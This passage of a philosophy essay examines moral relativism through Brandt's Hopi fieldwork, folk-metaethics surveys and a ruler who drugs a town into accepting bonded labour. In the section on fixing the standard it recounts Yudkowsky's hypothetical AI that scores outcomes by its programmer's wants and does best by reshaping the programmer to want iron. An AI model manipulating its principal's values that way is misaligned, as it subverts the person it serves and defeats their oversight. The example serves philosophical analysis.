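### Brandt and the Hopi

Richard Brandt looked for a moral difference that facts could not explain. He did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona and published *Hopi Ethics* in 1954. Hopi children sometimes caught small birds, tied strings to them and played with them so roughly that the birds' legs or wings broke. The birds usually died, and adults didn't object. Brandt thought most Americans he knew would condemn this.

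Brandt therefore looked for a difference in belief. People might see nothing wrong with the game if they thought that birds felt no pain, or that a god would reward the birds after death. But he found no sign that the Hopi held either belief, and he tentatively concluded that they had a different basic attitude to animal suffering. Self-interest is also a poor explanation of the difference, since the adults gained little from the game.

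Curry's survey of 60 societies included the Hopi, but none of its seven behaviours concerns animals, so it couldn't have detected the difference. People can agree about cooperation with one another and still disagree about how to treat beings who don't cooperate.

The case is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Michele Moody-Adams, a critic of relativism, has argued that it is very hard for a fieldworker to show that two groups understand an act the same way and differ only in how they evaluate it. Brandt could ask people whether birds feel pain, but it was harder to find out how vividly they imagined that pain, or whether they saw the game as cruelty or as clumsy affection. It is also unclear how far the two societies' principles differed. Many Americans in 1954 hunted birds for sport but would have objected to a child who tormented one at home. Perhaps both societies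 cared somewhat about animals and made different exceptions for familiar practices.

Even if the difference was fundamental, an objectivist could still say that the Hopi adults were wrong about the birds. The case would then support the second step of the argument but not the third. One such difference also wouldn't show that many moral disagreements are fundamental.

### What would settle the second step

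The best evidence would come from following people as they corrected their mistakes. Researchers could bring together people from the town and its neighbours who had no money at stake, and first make sure that everyone was judging the same practice in the same circumstances. They would then give both groups the same information about the labourers' lives and about what happened to poor families when nobody would lend to them, point out inconsistencies, and let each side hear the other's best arguments. If the two groups still disagreed years later, and the same happened with many other questions and societies, relativists would have good support for the second step. If people regularly came to agree, the second step would look doubtful.

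None of the cross-cultural studies comes close to testing whether moral disagreement would survive if people's errors were corrected. Curry and Alfano relied on descriptions of what people already thought, and Barrett and Awad recorded people's immediate answers. Brandt did check for some factual differences, but he couldn't correct them and see what happened. There is also no agreed list of what counts as an error. An objectivist may say that anyone who fails to imagine a labourer's exhaustion is still missing something, while a relativist may say that the person knows all the facts and doesn't care as much. The dispute about whether people's values would converge under extrapolation is unsettled for the same reasons.

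However, neither side needs certainty. According to the Stanford entry, it is unclear what would count as conclusive here, so the debate is about what we can plausibly expect. Objectivists can also admit exceptions, such as when a moral concept is vague. The second step is plausible for disagreements about how to rank shared values, where it is often hard to identify anyone's mistake. It is less plausible for bonded labour, because the 900 have so much to gain from it.

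### Whether relativism is the best explanation

Even if a disagreement survived every correction, relativism might not be the best explanation for it. *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* compares moral disputes with non-moral ones. In one example, John and Janice disagree about whether the population of Vancouver Island exactly a thousand years ago was odd or even. One of them is right, even though they will never settle it because the evidence no longer exists.

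A relativist will object that John and Janice are missing a fact, while the people in a fundamental moral dispute may know all the facts. But in any dispute about an objective matter, at least one side is missing the fact in dispute, so by this standard no such dispute could be a fair comparison. If there are objective moral facts, one side in a moral dispute is missing a fact too. The paper concludes that the argument from disagreement begs the question, since we can say that both sides are fully informed only if we already assume that there is no moral fact for them to miss.

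The relativist can avoid assuming relativism by saying only that both sides know all the *non-moral* facts. But the relativist must then explain, in the third step, why we shouldn't suppose that one side has missed a moral fact. Harman's claim that moral facts explain nothing we observe would help, because if it is true, a missed moral fact would add nothing to the explanation of the dispute. The argument would then depend heavily on Harman's claim and less on disagreement.

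Some objectivists claim that one moral framework is rationally better than the others. Kantians try to derive this framework from reason, and Aristotelians from human nature. Alasdair MacIntyre argues that people can sometimes use their imagination to understand a rival tradition and recognise that it is superior to their own. Relativists answer that this method will work only in some cases, and that Kantians and Aristotelians can't settle their own dispute.

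The relativist also has to rule out views on which neither side is right. Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, finds relativism a puzzling response to disagreement even if many disputes can't be settled. He asks why we shouldn't instead be nihilists, who say that there is no truth about these questions. Suppose two schools of astrology disagree about what it means to be born when Mars is rising, and nothing could ever settle it. Most of us would conclude that both schools are wrong, not that each is right relative to its own tradition.

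A relativist can reply that, unlike astrology, moral standards are necessary for people to live together, and that a shared code does give them reasons to act. The reply is sensible, but it relies on a theory like Harman's about how agreement creates obligations. We can't decide between relativism and nihilism from disagreement alone.

The argument also supports a different kind of relativism from the actual-agreement view, which implies that the traveller who condemns the 900 is mistaken. Anyone who starts from the idea that neither side is mistaken should instead accept appraiser's-group relativism, because only that version lets both her judgement and theirs be true.

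### Whether the two sides still disagree

The appraiser's version of relativism has its own problem, because it seems to imply that the moral disagreement relativists set out to explain doesn't exist. Suppose a neighbour says "bonded labour is wrong" and an owner says "it isn't wrong." If the neighbour means that it is wrong by her town's standards, and the owner means that it isn't wrong by his, each can accept what the other says.

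The philosopher Robert Streiffer points out that agreement creates a similar difficulty. Smith says that stealing is immoral, and Jones, who accepts a different code, replies, "That's true, stealing is immoral." Appraiser relativism implies that Jones has first endorsed a claim about Smith's standards and then made a separate claim about his own, whereas we would naturally think he has said the same thing twice.

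Wong replies that we usually talk about morality with people who share our values, so we overlook the unusual cases where "right" refers to different standards. Streiffer answers that deep moral disagreements are common within a single society, and even within a family. He also thinks we easily give up a mistaken belief about language once we see a counterexample. Most people think "Dogs dogs fight fight" can't be a grammatical sentence until they learn that it can mean that dogs that other dogs fight also fight. But after hearing about the cases relativists describe, we still think the neighbour and the owner disagree.

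One response is that the disagreement is practical. The neighbour wants the labourers freed, the owner wants to keep them, and they can't both get their way. This explains why the two might argue or even fight, but not why the neighbour thinks what the owner said is false.

On views like Pérez-Navarro's, each person assesses the same claim from their own context, so the neighbour and the owner contradict each other after all. However, if each can see that the other's claim is true by the other's standards, it is unclear what either should try to change.

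In *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2023), Katharina Sodoma suggests that when people from different communities seem to disagree about a moral fact, they may be negotiating which standard the word "wrong" should express. Two judges at a village show may likewise know everything about tomatoes and still argue about whether a tomato is a vegetable, because the answer determines which prize it can win. Sodoma wants this to explain why a moral disagreement with outsiders can give us a reason to reconsider our own views even if neither side has made a mistake.

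Jussi Suikkanen proposed that in a society with many moral codes, it is often unclear which code a speaker has in mind. Someone who says "Bonded labour is wrong" would then be making several claims at once, including that it is wrong by the speaker's code and that it is wrong by the listener's. The listener can disagree by rejecting any of them.

Both proposals show that relativists can account for real disagreement. But if the neighbour and the owner are negotiating about which standard to use, we can ask whether there is better reason to choose one. If there is, and it doesn't depend on either town's code, the objectivist has most of what he wanted. If there isn't, the negotiation may come down to what each side can get. The relativist can also accept that people assume moral truth is absolute, and argue that they should stop. That position is consistent, but it makes relativism a proposal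 for changing how people think about morality, not an account of what they have meant all along.

### Disagreement about relativism

Philosophers have long disagreed about relativism too, without settling the question. If disagreement that we can't resolve shows that there is no objective truth about bonded labour, it seems also to show that there is none about relativism. The argument would then undermine its own conclusion.

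A relativist can accept this and say that relativism is true relative to some philosophical frameworks and not others. An objectivist who doesn't share the relativist's framework would then have no reason to change his mind. That might satisfy someone who is a relativist about everything, but most moral relativists aren't, and they want to say that objectivists are simply wrong.

Relativists have a better reply, which is that disagreement about relativism differs from moral disagreement. They argue that relativism is the best explanation of certain moral disagreements, not that every persistent disagreement is about something with no objective answer. A different explanation may fit the dispute about relativism. Philosophers may have made mistakes that further argument would expose, for instance about what people mean by "wrong", or they may lack evidence about how moral beliefs develop.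 If so, reasoning could settle the dispute about relativism even though it couldn't settle fundamental moral disputes.

This removes the contradiction, but the relativist has to explain why the philosophical and moral disputes differ in this way. Philosophers on both sides of the debate about relativism are often well informed, have read each other's arguments and have no money at stake. We can't say the same of the 900. A relativist who expects further argument to settle the philosophical dispute will therefore find it hard to deny that it could settle the moral one too.

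## Whether people treat agreement as enough

Both relativists and objectivists have often assumed that ordinary people think of moral truth as absolute. Psychologists have been testing this assumption since the 1970s. They first asked children whether an authority could make a bad act all right, and later asked adults whether two people who disagree about a moral question can both be correct.

### What a teacher can allow

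Elliot Turiel and Larry Nucci proposed that even young children distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting, from conventional rules, such as not talking in class before the teacher calls on you. In their standard test, a researcher describes someone breaking a rule and asks the child how bad the act is, whether it would be wrong elsewhere, and why. The researcher also asks whether the act would be right if the teacher said the school had no rule about it.

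Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, criticise research on this distinction but report that its results have been remarkably consistent. Children typically say that hitting is wrong everywhere, even if a teacher allows it, because it hurts someone. They think talking out of turn is less serious and would be fine if the rule changed. Researchers have found the same pattern in children aged three and a half, in adults, in several countries and religions, and in children with autism.

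In a study published in 1993, Nucci and Turiel also asked Christian and Jewish children about God's authority. Most of the children said that stealing would still be wrong even if God commanded it. In effect, they answered Socrates' question in the *Euthyphro* by saying that God forbids stealing because it is wrong. But the Orthodox Jewish children also thought that authority couldn't change some religious rules that had nothing to do with harm, justice or rights.

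These answers count against the view that an authority's permission makes an act right. They are weaker evidence about agreement. A five-year-old who says that hitting would be wrong even without a school rule may know that her parents and nearly everyone else forbid it too. Someone who holds the actual-agreement view can also say that hitting would still be wrong, since one teacher can't change a society's moral code.

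### Harms that people excuse

Kelly and colleagues noticed that the harmful acts in these experiments were nearly always schoolyard ones, even when the people answering were imprisoned murderers. They tested a wider range of harms in an online survey of 1,635 adults, most of them in the United States. Each person read about one act, said whether it was OK, and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9. They then answered the same questions about a second version, in which the act took place at another time or place, or an authority had changed the rules.

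In one case, a sergeant physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, to prepare them for capture. In one version the Pentagon and his superiors have forbidden this, and in the other they allow it. Six of the nine cases varied permission in this way:

| Act | OK when forbidden | OK when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 9% | 58% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
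| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing prisoners | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |

Permission from an authority affected how people judged all six acts, which counts against the claim that people always judge harmful acts without regard to authority. But most people still rejected four of the acts when an authority allowed them, and 85 per cent rejected the abuse of prisoners.

Permission may also have changed the circumstances people were judging rather than the standard they applied. A teacher who spanks a pupil after her principal has forbidden it is breaking the law and disobeying instructions as well as hurting a child. Someone with a fixed moral standard could easily judge her more harshly than they would a teacher who has permission.

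Two other cases are closer to relativism, because they varied the time or place. In one, an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes. Many participants said this was OK if it happened 300 years ago, when, according to the story, almost everyone considered whipping an appropriate punishment, but not OK if it happened in 2004. In the other, 11 per cent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent said it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues take this difference to confirm a conjecture they draw from Harman and Bernard Williams, that people don't extend some moral rules to distant societies. But the difference is small, and acceptance alone doesn't explain it, because many people in the American South accepted slavery too. About nine in ten participants condemned slavery in both places, which suggests that few would excuse the 900 because their code permits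 bonded labour.

Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza repeated part of the study in 2009 and asked people to explain their answers. They concluded that people do think authority is irrelevant when they see a harmful act as unjust or a violation of someone's rights. On this account, the sergeant's superiors can make his exercises acceptable only if the trainees aren't being wronged, perhaps because they volunteered. Stich, Fessler and Kelly defended the original argument in a reply, *On the Morality of Harm*. The dispute is partly about whether harm alone triggers a moral response. Who is right matters less for the town, since the labourers can complain of injustice as well as harm.

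Other findings also challenge Turiel's theory, because they suggest that people don't draw the line between morality and convention in the same place everywhere. In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive acts that hurt nobody, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Students at elite universities treated these acts as matters of convention or personal taste, but most other people, especially in Brazil, condemned them as immoral. Mordecai Nisan similarly found that children in traditional Arab villages in Israel gave mostly moral responses to mixed-sex bathing and to calling a teacher by his first name. These findings don't support the actual-agreement view, because the people who condemned such acts thought that even some harmless acts were wrong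 whatever the rules said.

### Whether both sides can be right

Researchers also study what people think about moral truth by describing a disagreement and asking whether both sides could be right. In a 2004 study by Shaun Nichols, John says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says it isn't. About 78 per cent of participants said that one of them was right and the other wrong. The rest chose the answer that there is no absolute truth about it and that different cultures believe different things. The same year, Cecilia Wainryb and colleagues put a similar dispute to children. All the five- and seven-year-olds, and 94 per cent of the nine-year-olds, said that only one side could be right.

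Children's answers may partly reflect a general reluctance to accept that two people who disagree can both be right. Heiphetz and Young (2016) cite earlier findings that younger children are more likely than older ones to say that only one person can be right, even about matters of opinion or about why an unfamiliar dog isn't eating.

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked adults about a wider range of topics. In their first experiment, 50 Princeton students read 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste, and classed each as true, false or an opinion. In the second, 71 Princeton students and five seminarians said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement's truth.

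| Subject of the statement | Called it true (first experiment) | Said there could be a correct answer (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday | 61% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination | 54% | 79% |
| Giving to charity anonymously | 36% | 51% |
| Assisted death | 8% | 17% |
| Abortion | 2% | 22% |
| Driving on the left (a convention) | 86% | 83% |

The students then learned that someone else had disagreed with them, and said whether that person was surely mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3, where 3 meant that there was a correct answer and the other person was wrong. In the second experiment, factual statements averaged 2.70, ethical ones 2.60, conventions 1.97 and matters of taste 1.43. About 70 per cent of responses to ethical statements got the top score. However, the researchers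 asked students about disagreement only over statements they felt strongly about, and stronger agreement went with higher scores. The ethical average might have been lower if every student had judged a dispute about abortion.

The row about driving shows why "true" is a poor test of objectivism. More students answered "true" to the statement about driving on the left than to the one about robbing a bank, even though convention determines which side of the road people should use. Someone who thinks agreement makes robbery wrong could also say it is true that robbery is wrong.

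The question about disagreement has a similar weakness. If John and Fred live in the same society, the actual-agreement view also implies that one of them is mistaken. The answer "only one can be right" therefore doesn't show whether the person giving it is an objectivist, unless the two sides accept different codes.

### Judges from far away

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), compare moral questions with asking Americans whether January is a winter month. Most would say that anyone who answered no was mistaken, but they might change their minds if they remembered that January is a summer month in Australia. The researchers therefore varied how different the two sides of a moral disagreement were.

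In one study, researchers told 223 students in New York about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan, who tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. The students were asked to imagine that a classmate thought each act was wrong and another person thought it was permissible. For some students, the other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, from an invented warrior people in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in love or friendship whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two must be mistaken.

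Agreement averaged 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. A study of 151 students in Singapore found the same pattern, but weaker. In a third study, 61 students in South Carolina judged all three cases side by side and still answered them differently, so they apparently didn't regard the difference as a mistake.

The first study's average of 4.4 is close to the middle of the scale, so it doesn't show that students were relativists about the Mamilon. Students leaned further toward relativism, with an average of 3.3, in a later study about a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a second holiday and a woman who goes shopping after promising to take a sick child to hospital. Other students judged factual disputes with a Mamilon, such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter. Their average was 5.5, so the students weren't relativists about everything.

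Sarkissian and colleagues also tested whether the students meant that the Mamilon's belief was true or only that he had good reasons for it. They asked some students whether at least one belief must be incorrect and others whether at least one person must lack a good reason. For the moral cases, agreement averaged 2.93 on the first question and 4.4 on the second, so the students were more willing to call both beliefs correct than to call both well supported. This odd result suggests that they weren't confusing truth with good reasons.

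In one study that bears directly on the actual-agreement view, researchers told half of 118 students that Horace and Dylan were in the United States and the other half that they were in Algeria. If the students had held the actual-agreement view, their answers should have depended on where the act happened and not on where the person judging it was from. But the location of the act made no overall difference, while the judge's home made a large one. These students' answers therefore fit appraiser's-group relativism better.

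The Pentars are harder to interpret. They resemble Yudkowsky's pebble-sorters, and a student might have thought that a Pentar who calls murder "permissible" means something like "no obstacle to making pentagons". That student could think the Pentar and the classmate were both right, because they were talking about different things, without being a relativist about murder.

### Offering relativism as an answer

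People who say that both sides can be right may have different reasons. Some may think that each culture has its own moral truth, some that each individual does, and others that there is no moral truth. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, complain that most earlier studies didn't distinguish these views. They also think that some participants may have been reporting how certain they were, or whether they thought an act was wrong, rather than their view of the nature of morality.

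They began their own survey by explaining the difference between making a moral judgement and making a claim about what morality is. Participants had to pass two comprehension checks and were asked to set aside their own moral views. They then chose among detailed statements of the main positions. One was that an action is wrong only if the majority of your culture believes it is, which is very close to the actual-agreement view. Others were that wrongness is independent of what anyone thinks, that it depends on God's will, or that it depends on what you yourself believe. In another task, participants chose whether morality is most like science or mathematics, religion, social convention, personal taste, superstition or an exclamation such as "Yeah!"

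Most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. Many thought that moral truth depends on both their own beliefs and the dominant beliefs in their culture. This is probably the best survey evidence that some people treat agreement as making things right. But these two standards can conflict. Ada, the dissenter among the 900, thinks bonded labour is wrong, while the dominant belief in her town is that it isn't. She is right if her own belief determines moral truth, but wrong if her culture's does.

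Asking participants to set aside their moral views stops them from simply reporting that they disapprove of theft. But the argument that torture would still be wrong if everyone approved of it relies on the kind of conviction they were asked to set aside. People might choose the statement about majorities in the abstract and then refuse to apply it to a majority that approved of torture.

More recently, Moss and colleagues (2025) report that people seem to think some moral issues are objective and others relative, and that their answers shift with the social distance between the two sides and with how much consensus they see. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have replicated some of the findings on objectivity, and some studies have used more diverse samples than the usual American students. It also reports that people give more objectivist answers when they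 are competing rather than cooperating, and that wanting to punish someone can produce such answers. If so, many people may not have a settled theory of moral truth for surveys to find.

### Consensus as a sign of truth

People are more likely to see a moral question as objective if they think most others agree about it. Goodwin and Darley (2012) found this in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?* They also ran an experiment in which people who learned that the vast majority agreed about an issue were more likely to think it had a single true answer than people who learned that only a bare majority did.

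Ayars and Nichols argue in *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) that people use consensus as evidence, rather than thinking it makes moral judgements true. If nearly everyone who looks at a picture says it contains a triangle, you have reason to think there is a fact about what it contains. If half of them call a piece of music beautiful and half don't, you might suspect that its beauty depends on the listener.

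Ayars and Nichols asked about universal truth, which makes their interpretation more plausible. On the actual-agreement view, a society's agreement gives no reason to call a judgement true for everyone. But the experiments don't rule out the other interpretation, because someone could think that the agreement of all humanity makes a judgement true for everyone. A better test would be to tell people that nearly everyone approves of an act they themselves find appalling. Those who treat consensus as evidence might become a little less confident that the act was wrong, while those who think consensus makes acts right should conclude that it had become right.

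In the last of their studies, Ayars and Nichols found that people who reject universal moral truth still tend to regard highly unusual moral opinions as mistaken. Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, in *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, compare this to a disagreement about the season. Suppose 49 per cent of people say it is summer, 49 per cent say it is winter, and you are among the 2 per cent who say it is autumn. You can accept that the season depends on the hemisphere and still suspect that you have made a mistake.

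Treating consensus as evidence can give a majority surprising influence. Sytsma and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 people. "Universalists", who think a question has one true answer, switch sides if they estimate that at least 70 per cent of people disagree with them. "Relativists" don't switch unless they first become universalists, which takes a consensus of at least 95 per cent. By these rules, a labourer who opposed bonded labour but noticed that 90 per cent of his town accepted it would come to accept it if he were a universalist, but not if he were a relativist. The researchers acknowledge that real people may not behave like this.

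The simulations also show how a consensus can become worthless as evidence. Populations of only universalists quickly reached complete agreement unless they started almost evenly split. Most who switched did so because others already held the view, so their agreement added no independent support. In *Simulating Metaethics*, Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) therefore question whether relying on consensus is as reasonable as Nichols has argued, since it depends on several substantial assumptions about how moral beliefs form.

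### What the answers can prove

Some objectivists argue that because morality seems objective to ordinary people, we should presume that it is until we have a reason to doubt it. Pölzler and Wright think their results may reverse the presumption. The evidence is probably too mixed to create much of a presumption either way. But it makes it hard to claim that everyone already assumes objectivism, or that "wrong" obviously refers to a group's standards.

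Surveys can help establish what people mean by "wrong", but they can't settle whether anything is wrong, and neither can Enoch's joke about spinach. If everyone in the town used "wrong" to mean "forbidden by our code", the 900 would be speaking truly when they said bonded labour wasn't wrong. But a labourer could accept that definition and still ask whether the town ought to let him go.

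## Agreement produced by a powerful agent

A ruler with enough power over people's minds could stop the labourer from asking that question. On the actual-agreement view, he could also make bonded labour right by changing what people accept:

1. An act is right for a group if the moral code that the group accepts permits it.
2. A sufficiently powerful agent can change which code a group accepts.
3. So the agent can make almost any act right for a group by changing people's minds first.
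4. But nobody can make an act such as torture for fun right by getting people to accept it.
5. So premise 1 is false.

The earlier argument about a world that approves of torture left open why people there approve. In this argument, the person who wants to do the act also causes the approval. We expect moral rules to limit what people do when they would rather do something else, and a rule can't limit someone who can change it whenever he likes. If agreement can make an action right, and freeing the labourers would cost the ruler 5,000 coins a year, he could instead stop doing wrong by spending 2,000 coins once to change their attitudes.

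### The town after the alteration

Suppose a practice is right only if everyone it affects accepts it. The 100 reject the town's code, so bonded labour is wrong. The ruler then puts a drug in the wells that serve the labourers' quarter. Over a month, the drug makes the 100 feel, calmly and sincerely, that people who can't pay their debts ought to work in bondage. They know as much about their own lives as before, but all 1,000 people now accept the practice.

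We can judge the drugging separately from the labour. The old code in the table below is the set of rules that all 1,000 people accepted before the ruler acted. It didn't permit bonded labour, because the 100 rejected that, and it forbade drugging people without their knowledge. The ruler can leave the rule against drugging in place or drug the whole town into dropping it.

| | By the old code | By the new code, if he changes only attitudes to bonded labour | By the new code, if he also changes attitudes to drugging |
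|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the 100 in bonded labour | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Drugging the 100 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A relativist can at least say that the ruler acted wrongly. In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) calls an account "action-indexed" if it makes an act's wrongness depend on how the agent's society would react to it at the time. On such an account, the drugging was wrong because the old code still applied when the ruler did it, and it stays wrong even if the whole town later approves of it.

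This doesn't help the 100 very much, because next year's labour falls under the new code and so will be right. We would normally say that someone who gets a signature by drugging the signer has no contract, and the town could have a similar rule that acceptance produced by drugs doesn't count. But the ruler could drug people into dropping that rule too. If he first drugs everyone into thinking that drugging people is fine, only that first dose breaks the code, and he can then drug the 100 without doing anything wrong.

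Objectivists have a related problem if their principle is that nobody may make people work against their will, because the ruler seems to have satisfied it by making the 100 willing. They will want to add that consent doesn't count when somebody has manufactured it. Unlike relativists, they can say this is true whatever the town accepts, so no drug can change it. But they still have to explain what manufacturing consent is.

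### God, the sovereign and the Party

Divine command theory, on which God's commands make acts right, faces a version of Socrates' question in the *Euthyphro*. Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, complained that on this theory any act, however wicked, would become righteous if God commanded it. Defenders usually reply that God is loving and would never command cruelty. Robert Adams built this into his version, on which an act is wrong if it goes against the commands of a *loving* God. The reply protects the theory from Cudworth's examples, but it seems to assume that love is better than cruelty before God commands anything. It also doesn't help people whose ruler isn't loving. And while God only issues commands, the ruler changes what people accept, so they may think they are following their own judgement.

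Hobbes gave a human ruler some of this power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people without a government call whatever they want good and whatever they hate evil, and so need a common judge. He made the civil law the measure of good and evil actions. He also let the sovereign decide which doctrines people may teach, because he thought that people's actions come from their opinions. He compared the minds of common people to clean paper, on which public authority can print anything. He held that subjects can't accuse their sovereign of injustice, because they have authorised what he does, but that a sovereign can still do wrong by breaking the law of nature, which no sovereign made.

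In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the ruling Party controls news, records and language. Winston Smith writes in his diary that freedom is the freedom to say that two plus two make four. O'Brien, a Party official, tortures him until he is ready to believe that they make five, and tells him that reality exists only in the mind of the Party.

Many readers have taken Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a defence of objective truth. Richard Rorty disagreed in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989). He thought it mattered that Winston could say what he believed without getting hurt, not whether "two plus two is four" is true. On Rorty's reading, O'Brien wants to break Winston and could have used any belief Winston cared about to do it. Rorty concluded that if we protect freedom, we don't need to protect truth separately.

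James Conant replied in "Freedom, Cruelty, and Truth" (2000) that the Party takes away more than the freedom to speak. People in Winston's world can hardly form a belief by finding out how things are, because agreement with the Party is the only test left. Winston remembers events that the Party has erased from the records. Rorty had elsewhere treated justification as depending on what a person's peers will accept. By that standard Winston's memories are unjustified, because everyone around him would reject them.

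Conant seems right that Winston has lost something besides safety. But Rorty's position gives a relativist a way to condemn the Party without appealing to objective truth. The Party prevents people from talking freely, which matters to Rorty's own liberal society. This criticism doesn't depend on what the Party's subjects have come to think, although there may be none of them left to make it.

### Fixing the standard

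A relativist could try to stop the ruler by adopting the rigid reading, on which "right" refers to the standard its speakers have now. Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* illustrates the need for something like this with an AI designed to do whatever its programmer wants. The AI assigns a value of 20 to an outcome where the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and a value of 60 to one where he strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. It gives no value to things he doesn't want. If X is hard to get and Y is something common, like iron atoms, the AI does best by changing the programmer until he strongly wants iron, and then producing a great deal of it.

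Yudkowsky argues that we can't repair this design by adding prohibitions. An AI forbidden to change its programmer at all couldn't talk to him, since talking to people changes them. If the prohibition covers only certain ways of changing him, the AI has a reason to look for others.

He then compares two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", the first calculator works out what 2 + 3 is. The second works out what it will display, so whatever number it displays is the correct answer. Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first calculator when we ask what is right. On the actual-agreement view, the town is like the second, because whatever code the townspeople end up with is correct.

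One reader objected that people sometimes change their desires to make them easier to satisfy, for example by studying ascetic philosophies. He asked whether anyone would turn down a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that such people change only what they want as a means to something else, not their deepest values. That might be true of someone who takes the pill, though it is less obviously true of an ascetic.

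David Lewis faced the same difficulty with a theory of value in general, in *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989. He held, roughly, that our values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that for Lewis, valuing something means desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions concern how fully we can imagine it. "We" may include only the speaker if other people have different dispositions. Lewis denied that his theory implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but he admitted that "it comes too close for comfort".

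The rigid reading avoids that implication, because a drug that changed our dispositions would not change the standard. It also fits the judgement that torture would still be wrong if everyone approved of it. *Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* contrasts that judgement with our ready agreement that brownies wouldn't be sweet if our taste were different. The paper's explanation is that our emotions allow certain features of an act, such as the pain it causes, to matter to us morally, but the act is wrong because of those features and not because of our emotions.

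Vallentyne argues that a theory with a rigid standard is a form of objectivism. We might explain what "water" refers to by pointing to the clear stuff in our rivers, but that stuff is H₂O, and water would still be H₂O if something else filled the rivers. Suppose, similarly, that the townspeople's present reactions determine what "wrong" refers to, and that they react against acts that cause needless suffering. Then being wrong is causing needless suffering, and nothing people accept later can change which acts do that. The rigid reading therefore prevents the ruler from making an act right by changing what people accept, but it also gives up the claim that agreement makes acts right, since agreement only helps to determine what the word "right" means.

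After the drug has worked, the ruler's subjects can likewise say that "right" refers to the standard they have now, and that bonded labour would be right even if an antidote turned them all against it. Bostrom accepts something like this about people whose norm is "might makes right". When they say this in their own language, they may be saying something true, although the equivalent sentence in ours wouldn't be true. He also wonders whether the point matters.

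*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) quotes Street's claim that no standard independent of everyone's evaluative attitudes determines "whose sense of the word 'good' is right or better". The philosopher Timothy Williamson replied in 2025 that if two groups mean different things by "good", both might be stating truths that don't depend on anybody's mind. That is possible, but it wouldn't help the old town much, because there would be truths about what is right in both the old sense and the new one, and the altered townspeople would care only about those in the new sense.

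The rigid reading is more useful before the alteration. A ruler who still shares the town's standard and is wondering whether to drug the wells can't tell himself that the labour will soon be right, because it won't be right in the sense he now gives the word.

Even then, the standard can't be completely fixed, or people could never improve their basic values. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether someone whose preferences change means something different by "should" before and after, or is mistaken at one of those times. He also asked whether it matters if the change came from better information. Yudkowsky allows changes that come from good moral arguments, but not those that come from pills. A relativist who wants to follow him has to say which other changes to allow.

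### Discounting agreement with the wrong causes

Bernard Williams offered a principle for telling them apart in an essay published in 2005, after his death. People's acceptance of a justification for a coercive power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. Williams was writing about when governments are legitimate, not about what makes acts right, but we can apply the principle to the town. The ruler holds the 100 in bondage and has drugged them into agreeing that he may, so their agreement doesn't justify the practice. Habermas reaches a similar result because he excludes any agreement that comes from domination or manipulation.

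This seems the natural thing to say about the drug, but exactly what the principle covers is less clear. Suppose the drug came instead from a foreign merchant who wants to go on buying the town's cheap grain. The people who hold the labourers didn't produce the labourers' acceptance, so it would count under Williams's principle as stated. But the merchant's drug seems no better than the ruler's.

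If we extended the principle so that no attitude produced by drugs counted, it would also apply to a different ruler who drugged the 900 into opposing bonded labour. If a large majority's acceptance is enough to make a practice right, their old approval would still stand and bonded labour would still be right. Many people would be inclined to count the new attitudes, even if they thought it wrong to drug anyone. That inclination suggests we judge the influence partly by whether its results are good.

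Williams had also suggested, in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. This test doesn't require us to approve of the results. Many labourers whose owners had taught them to accept their position would presumably give up that belief. But a ruler could design a drug that also made its victims grateful for having been given it, so that they would keep their beliefs even after learning the truth. We would have to ask them before the drug took effect to get the right answer.

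The deeper problem is where the standard for good and bad influence comes from. If it is part of the town's code, the ruler can change that part first. If it isn't, at least one standard applies to the town whether or not anyone there accepts it. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch defends the more general objection that anyone who counts only some of our responses must give a reason for choosing those.

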